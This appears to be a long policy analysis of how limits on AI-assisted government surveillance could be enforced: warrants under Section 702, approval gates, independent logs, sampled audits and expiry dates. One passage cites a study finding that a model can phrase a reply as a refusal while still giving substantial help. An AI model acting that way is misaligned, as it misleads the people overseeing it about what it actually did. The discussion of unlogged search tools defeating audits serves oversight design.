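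An expiry date lets lawmakers take account of who is in power, which few other limits do. Members of Congress who did not trust the new intelligence chief could withhold the surveillance power by not voting for it. But the surveillance continued, because a special court had approved the programme in March for another year, and that approval outlasts the law. Companies still have to comply, and the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, warned that any that refused would risk heavy fines. The lapse will therefore not affect collection until March 2027, nine months after the vote.

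Intelligence chiefs asked Congress in November to restore Section 702 of FISA. By 18 November nobody had decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Guariglia (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, argued that it deserves a separate debate. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two leading Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes over. Supporters regard the programme as one of the country's most important intelligence tools, and a gap in March could mean losing information that cannot be recovered later.

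A warrant rule would leave three gaps for AI monitoring. First, if it applied to searches about a named American, it might not cover an officer who asks a language model to summarise every message about a planned protest, even though the summary could include many Americans. Second, it would not protect foreigners, so a Polish politician who uses an American email service could still be a target. Third, Section 702 governs data that companies have to hand over. An agency that buys location records from a broker does not need it, so neither the lapse nor such a warrant rule would affect the immigration agency's use of Webloc.

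### Suppliers' terms

An AI company can forbid surveillance in its terms of use, as spyware vendors forbid attacks on journalists. If an agency uses the model through the company's service, the company is better placed than Paragon was to notice a breach, because the queries pass through its computers. But an intelligence agency is unlikely to let a foreign company read its queries, and may insist on running the model on its own machines.

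When police run a downloaded model, the law is the only safeguard. The EU's AI Act exempts most free and open-source systems, but not from the bans in Article 5, so a European police force that used a downloaded model for a banned purpose would still be breaking the law.

A company can also easily rewrite its terms to win a contract, and an agency can move to a supplier with looser ones. Cutting off an agency hurts it only if the other suppliers' models are worse, and several companies already offer models good enough to read 85,000 messages.

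| Limit | Who could detect a breach, and how | Who can impose a cost | Would it outlast a change of government or contract? | Security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act bans | National authorities, if the police report the use or somebody complains | National authorities; the AI Office for some companies | Yes, unless the EU amends the Act | **Exempt** for national security |
| AI Act rules on logs | National authorities, from the system's own log, from December 2027 or August 2030 | The same | Yes, though the EU has already postponed them | **Exempt** for national security |
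| AI convention | Nobody yet, as it is not in force | Nobody yet | A country can choose not to ratify | **Exempt** |
| European Convention on Human Rights | People who challenge the law, without proof that anyone searched their data | The Strasbourg court, years later | Yes, but governments can be slow to comply | Covered |
| German ruling of 2023 | Anyone who reads the police law; for a single search, only someone with the police records | The Constitutional Court, by striking down the law | Yes, it binds later governments | Not decided |
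| US Section 702 | The special court that approves the programme each year | Congress, by not renewing it, after a delay | No, it depends on each renewal | Written for them; **no warrant** to search Americans' messages |
| AI suppliers' terms | The supplier, if the model runs on its service | The supplier, by ending access | No | Depends on the contract |

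## Which limits on AI monitoring could be enforced?

Spyware leaves traces on the target's phone, but a search of location records or stored messages leaves traces only on the agency's own computers. An enforceable limit on AI monitoring therefore requires that evidence of each search be recorded and given to someone the agency does not control. Many proposals for doing this come from the United States, where the dispute over Section 702 has revealed in unusual detail how officers search data they already hold.

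### Approving the search as well as the person

Polish judges approved surveillance under legal headings so broad that one judge thinks he unknowingly allowed the use of Pegasus. A request to use AI monitoring should name the tool, the data and the question, and estimate how many people's records the search would cover. The question should be specific enough for a judge to weigh, such as "list the phones that were near all four burglaries" rather than "obtain data from information systems".

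A request to a judge has to name the data and its source, because agencies often buy data. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study of European intelligence services by the think tank Interface, cites journalists' work on 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people, including military personnel. If the request omits the source, a judge may assume that the police gathered such data lawfully.

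The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which members of both American parties introduced in March 2026, would partly do this. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) explains that agencies would need a warrant to read Americans' communications collected under Section 702. Law enforcement would also need one for Americans' location data, however it got the data, including by purchase. There are exceptions for imminent threats to life, consent, and people already under a court order.

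The bill requires a warrant to read the messages, which would close a gap that AI has opened. The existing restrictions apply when an analyst enters an American's name, email address or other identifier. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that a language model asked who is organising a protest can find a person without anyone entering an identifier, even if she never wrote the word "protest". Under the bill, officers would need a warrant to read her messages however the system found her. The law would also have to require a warrant for a model's summary of her messages, or officers could avoid the requirement by reading summaries instead.

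American judges disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. According to Brookings, an appeals court in 2019 and a district court in the same case in December 2024 supported the idea, but the special court that supervises Section 702 rejected it. Joe Biden's administration also opposed a warrant rule, so resistance does not come from only one party.

Requiring warrants would cause delays, as the Foundation for American Innovation concedes, but the workload looks manageable. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* calculates from government figures that 62 to 98 percent of such searches would need no warrant under most proposals, because the FBI could first check whether the person had been in contact with a foreign target. That leaves about 150 to 2,800 applications a year, compared with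 about 9,000 surveillance requests at the Warsaw Regional Court alone. However, the FBI's count of searches is incomplete, and the true number could be much higher.

A better objection is that investigators work by asking one question after another, and they cannot go back to a judge each time an answer suggests a new one. The judge could instead approve a scope that specifies the offence, the period, the data and the maximum number of people whose records officers may open. Officers could then ask any question within that scope, but would need a new approval to go further.

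### Refusals built into the software

German law already requires the software used to read a suspect's messages to be technically unable to collect more than the order allows. An AI monitoring system could similarly be built to return no data unless the officer enters a valid approval number.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, works through an example from purchasing. The system holds any order above a set value until a named person approves, changes or denies it, and it records every step. If nobody decides in time, it denies the order. With the same default in a surveillance system, a search would be blocked if an overworked reviewer didn't get to it in time. Some urgent searches would stall, so the system would need an emergency route that alerts a judge at once.

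Teaching a model to refuse improper requests is a much weaker safeguard than a gate that checks for an approval number. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) warns that a model can phrase a reply as a refusal and still give substantial help, which overall refusal rates may hide. Many surveillance requests also sound like ordinary data analysis, but the gate works without any judgment of the officer's intent.

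There is still an argument for training models to follow the law. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, points out that governments have always depended on people who could refuse an unlawful order, as several South Korean commanders did in 2024. If software replaces those people, a model trained to follow the law as well as its instructions might provide some of the same resistance. Forethought admits that nobody has settled which laws such a model should follow or how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them.

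Who sets the rules also matters. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that the Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use" and moved to blacklist the company when it refused. Anthropic sued, and in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies.

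On 5 June President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. With limited exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

The government has a serious argument that elected officials should not have to depend on a company's opinion of which surveillance is acceptable. Poland's experience with NSO's servers shows the danger of letting a vendor control a security system. But the memorandum restricts companies and adversaries, which leaves room for a court to hold the controls. Amodei, who is a party to the dispute as Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that judges or a legal review panel hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons.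 A court could hold the keys to a surveillance gate in the same way.

The Section 702 court may already have come close to this. The American Prospect (2026) reports that it ordered agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" they use to search Americans' information. The opinion was still classified, so outsiders could not check what the court required.

### A log that covers every search

Those filter tools show how a log can fail without anyone altering it. In April 2024 Congress required FBI agents to get approval before searching Section 702 data for information about an American, and to record their reasons. But the FBI had an "advanced filter function" that listed everyone who had been in contact with a foreign target. Agents could pick someone from the list and read that person's messages. The FBI did not count these searches as queries, so it logged none of them.

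Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024, took months to decide whether the searches counted, and had it switched off in early 2025. They told the court they had no historical data to check the searches against. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the number of searches and the rate of violations therefore remain unknown. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) cites press reports that the FBI then used a similar tool, and that the National Security Agency and the CIA also had such tools.

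The database itself should log every record it releases, whether an officer typed a name, clicked on a list or started an AI agent that ran 200 searches by itself. Then the agency could not exempt a tool from logging by calling its searches something else.

An independent body should hold the log. *VAMS* (2018) describes a design that lets auditors detect missing or altered entries and catch a server that shows different versions to different people. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) describes a log that auditors can read in full, while individuals can see only the requests for their own data. It also describes a cryptographic proof that an agency followed a secret approval procedure. The proof reveals some statistics but nothing about the cases. Such a proof would largely answer the Italian agencies' complaint that checking the Graphite logs would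 expose their secrets. Neither method can detect a search of a second copy of the data that isn't connected to the log.

Forethought proposes that American agencies log all their use of AI, that the law treat the logs as federal records, and that software flag suspicious use to a court or a congressional committee. Foreign spies would want such a log, since it would show whom the state is investigating. The independent body could hold the encrypted entries and a judge could hold the key, so that a thief would need to break into both.

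Record-keeping also takes officers' time and can discourage them from searching. FBI employees told the Justice Department's inspector general that "audit fatigue" had made some of them less willing to search Section 702 data, partly because they feared discipline. The Brennan Center argues in Just Security that a judge's approval could replace several layers of internal checks, and that an agent with a weak case would risk only a refusal. That is plausible, but the centre campaigns for warrants, and nobody has tried this approach on these searches.

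### What a 5 percent sample would find

An inspector who cannot read every query can examine a random sample. If she examines 5 percent of queries, she has a 95 percent chance of missing any given abusive one, so her chance of examining at least one of *n* abusive queries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 40 percent for 10 abusive queries and 92 percent for 50.

Examining 5 percent of queries would take little staff time. The Los Angeles police made 1,319 queries in their Cobwebs system in 2023, and one inspector could examine 66 of them, at two hours each, in less than four weeks.

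But the calculation assumes that every query is logged and that the inspector recognises abuse. The FBI case contradicts the first assumption. The Polish commission's finding that courts gave their consent on the basis of "manipulated facts" contradicts the second, because a political search with a convincing false reason looks like a legitimate one. The next table shows what happens in two cases. In the first, officers run four in five abusive queries through an unlogged tool. In the second, the log is complete, but because of false reasons the inspector recognises only one in ten of the abusive queries she draws.

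| Abusive queries in a year | Complete log, honest reasons | Four in five not logged | Inspector recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 40% | 22% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | 63% |

If officers ran all their abusive queries through the unlogged tool, the chance would be zero, however large the sample.

An inspector can be more likely to catch false reasons for queries if she opens the complete case file for each one and checks whether the investigation ever existed outside the request. She could also examine every search that returned the records of a politician, journalist, judge or lawyer, and sample only the rest. She would have to identify those searches by their results, since a question about "people likely to attend the rally" names nobody.

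### Inspectors and published figures

Inspectors must be able to access surveillance systems without asking permission. Dutch inspectors have direct access to the intelligence services' computers, whereas Britain's commissioner had to wait for documents until a new foreign secretary took office. Italy's parliament could have used its own experts to search Graphite's logs if it had had the staff and the will.

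Staff are the main cost. *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, 2019) argued that the growing volume of data would overwhelm oversight bodies that did not use technology of their own. Its seven proposed tools, summarised by about:intel, include audit trails. Britain's oversight body takes advice on technology from a panel of six experts, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. Forethought wants more capacity for the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends audit rights and the ability to evaluate AI systems in-house. It also recommends public development of AI infrastructure for core functions, so that the state does not depend on one company. An inspector who searched an agency's logs with that agency's own AI would be similarly dependent on the agency.

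Every additional person with access is a possible leak, as agencies may object, but a few vetted inspectors add little to the risk from the hundreds of officers who already use such systems. The Dutch services work under this arrangement.

Parliament should also require yearly figures, broken down by tool, on requests, refusals, changes and urgent searches that no judge later approved. Poland publishes refusals, which is the only reason outsiders noticed that its judges had become stricter in 2024. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) combined government statistics with company reports on these secret demands for customer records, and found inconsistencies that the agencies then corrected.

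The figures need a fixed legal definition because what the FBI counts has changed over time. It reported up to 3.4 million searches for Americans in 2021 and about 200,000 after it changed a default setting in its software. Its 2023 figure was 57,094, but by then it was roughly counting people instead of searches. Its 2024 figure of 5,518 left out searches made with a filter tool. Some of the decline was real, but nobody can tell how much.

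### Telling people when no phone holds a trace

Notification matters more for AI monitoring than for spyware, because no laboratory or phone company can warn people that AI is monitoring them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of North Carolina's AI rules, observes that an agency can meet all its internal duties without the person affected ever learning that it used AI. A duty to notify should therefore come with a right to act on the notice.

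An agency should have to notify the people it has monitored after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless an independent body agrees to a delay. This makes the agency justify secrecy. The main objection is that a notice can warn a suspect's associates, which is a reason to delay it and leave out the method.

Notifying everyone found in a search by description can intrude on them more than the search did. If the police list 1,400 phones that were in a square, for example, the records contain no names, so the police would have to identify the owners before notifying them. They could instead notify only the people they went on to identify or investigate, and publish the place and hours of the search once that was safe. Anyone who had been in the square could then complain.

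People who are not notified of surveillance also need somewhere to ask about it. In Sweden, the Commission on Security and Integrity Protection checks on request whether someone has been unlawfully monitored and replies to them, according to the EOS Committee's *Brief overview of intelligence and security oversight bodies in certain countries*. The commission's chair must have been a judge, and the parties in parliament propose most of its members. People can ask without proof, but they have to trust the commission's answer.

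### Evidence, officers and money

Courts can make unlawful searches less useful by excluding the evidence they produce, as the appeal judges in Wrocław did with material that probably came from Pegasus. The drawback is that some guilty people go free. For AI monitoring, the rule would also have to cover any later evidence that resulted from an unlawful search, because officers can use a search to choose whose phone to tap and then show the court only the tap.

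Defence lawyers can object to a search only if they know about it, and none of those a Texas newspaper asked about Tangles could point to a court record that mentioned it. Prosecutors should therefore have to disclose any AI monitoring used in a case. Amodei has also proposed that people facing government action have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That could be cheap when the task is reading, since the strongest models can read 85,000 messages for about $34.

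Excluding evidence does not deter an official who never intended to go to court. Whoever leaked Brejza's altered messages wanted them broadcast rather than used to convict him. That kind of abuse calls for personal liability. The Polish parliamentary commission notified prosecutors about 11 people, including the former minister Zbigniew Ziobro, naTemat reports. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, told the site that the commission's report should also lead to changes in the law.

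A useful law would make it a crime to bypass the gate or the log, or to conceal relevant facts from the judge. The first two offences, like the Polish charges over accreditation, would be easy to prove without showing a political motive. The officer who starts an AI agent should answer for the searches it makes. The time limit for prosecution should begin only when the target is told of the surveillance, or a government could stay in office until it expired. The best objection is that officers will avoid lawful searches for fear of prosecution, but the law would not punish an officer who used the gate and gave the judge honest facts, even if the suspicion proved wrong.

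The American memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use of AI, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes that such accountability works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks.

Auditors can help before anyone goes to court, as they did in Poland by tracing 25 million zloty. Agencies should report purchases of personal data and AI monitoring on a separate budget line and list the supplier, the data and the number of licences. The Pentagon admits to buying commercial data but has not revealed how much. POGO, an American watchdog group, cites an inspector general's finding of systemic failures by the Department of Homeland Security to follow its own rules on buying technology.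 If publishing the details would help an adversary, agencies could give them to the auditors in secret. An agency could still run a free, downloaded model, but it would have to pay for fresh location data.

### Expiry dates

If a surveillance power has an expiry date, its supporters must win a vote to keep it. Supporters of Section 702 failed to win one in June, and the power lapsed.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target once the existing court orders run out, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Ending the programme would therefore slow surveillance but not stop it, which partly answers the objection that an expiry date endangers the country.

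The government may be able to get round an expiry date by using another legal authority. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. Executive Order 12333 already permits bulk collection abroad without court supervision, and it has no expiry date. An expiry date therefore has to apply to the activity, whatever legal authority the agency uses.

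The data need expiry dates too. American agencies generally have to delete Americans' messages after five years unless a senior official determines in writing that they serve a foreign intelligence purpose. According to Just Security's article on foreign intelligence, a model could write such justifications far faster than officials could consider them. A yearly cap on exceptions would prevent this, though it might force an agency to delete something useful.

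### Uses to forbid outright

Some critics think conditions are the wrong approach. Guariglia (2026) told Congress that the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes any use of generative AI for mass government surveillance, partly because secrecy prevents the public and lawmakers from learning when the models make mistakes. Friedman and Citron (2024), two American law professors, argue that indiscriminate collection of personal data should "cease, at least until the rule-of-law requisites are met". The Decoder reports that Amodei has called AI-powered mass surveillance of a country's own people entirely illegitimate, although he accepts using the same tools against foreign autocracies.

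A government's ban on "mass surveillance" could change nothing, because the forbidden act is hard to define. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no further restriction was needed because the law already bars mass surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon does not count its purchases of Americans' location data as surveillance.

A ban on particular queries would be harder to evade. A law could forbid agencies to select or score people by their political opinions, or to search a whole population without facts that point to a specific danger, whatever the source of the data. A logged query for everyone with "unAmerican" views, an example from Just Security, would then prove the offence without an inspector having to assess the reason for it. The police can fairly object that violent extremism and political opinion overlap. They could still search for threats and weapons, or for the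 associates of a known suspect, but the ban would sometimes delay them in finding a dangerous person.

### What if the government repeals the rules?

The strongest objection to all these safeguards is that the governments most in need of restraint can remove them. A party that controls parliament and wants to spy on its opponents can change the law, replace the inspector and switch off the gate. Greece's governing majority barred the privacy authority from telling people about national-security wiretaps, and Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's AI safeguards for national security.

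No rule can prevent this, but rules differ in how long their removal takes and who notices. The times below are rough estimates.

| Limit | How a government could remove it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's terms | Choose another supplier | Weeks or months | Readers of the contract, if it is public |
| Executive policy | Sign a new one | A day | Everyone, unless it is secret |
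| Gate controlled by the agency | Change the software | Hours | Probably nobody outside |
| Log held by an independent body | Stop sending entries | Hours | That body, at once |
| Independent inspector | Appoint a loyalist or cut the budget | Months | Mostly specialists |
| Ordinary law | Win a vote in parliament | Days to months | The opposition and the press |
| Expiry date | Win a vote to renew the power | By a fixed date | The opposition and the press |
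| EU regulation | Persuade the European Parliament and other governments | Many months | People across the EU |
| Constitutional ruling | Amend the constitution or capture the court | Years | The whole country |

Executive policies and gates that the agency controls are the weakest limits, and gates are the worse of the two because outsiders cannot see when one is removed. An independent log can be switched off just as quickly, but outsiders would notice that entries had stopped, and the government cannot erase the entries they already hold. That is a good reason to send entries out immediately instead of once a year.

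Making a rule slow to remove matters most when an election is near. If a government decides in May to read a rival's messages before an October vote, a rule that a minister can change in an afternoon will not protect the rival, but one that takes a year to remove will, even if the government eventually removes it.

Ordinary reforms can also weaken oversight without looking like an attack on it. *Preventing the weakening of oversight in the German intelligence law reform* (Wetzling, 2026) warned that planned changes to Germany's foreign intelligence law could reduce independent oversight, and called for a wider remit for the council that carries it out. Germany's government has no known plan to spy on its opponents, but future governments would inherit the weaker rules. Requiring more than a simple majority to reduce an inspector's powers would help, but it would also make bad rules harder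 to correct.

A government may also leave the rules in place and ignore them, as the Greek intelligence service did when it withheld Koukakis's file. Safeguards that require the agency to report something are vulnerable to this. An access control whose keys a court holds is less vulnerable, because the agency gets no data until it complies, though a government could still copy the database and search it elsewhere.

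The most durable limit is to prevent the data from being collected. A new government can repeal a ban on recording people's movements, but it cannot recover movements that nobody recorded. A law that only forbids agencies to buy location data gives weaker protection, because the records still exist. Webloc's go back as far as three years, so a government that repealed the law could have up to three years of its opponents' movements the next day. The law would also have to stop brokers from collecting and keeping the records, which would cost the advertising industry money and deprive the police of some leads in cases like the Tucson burglaries.
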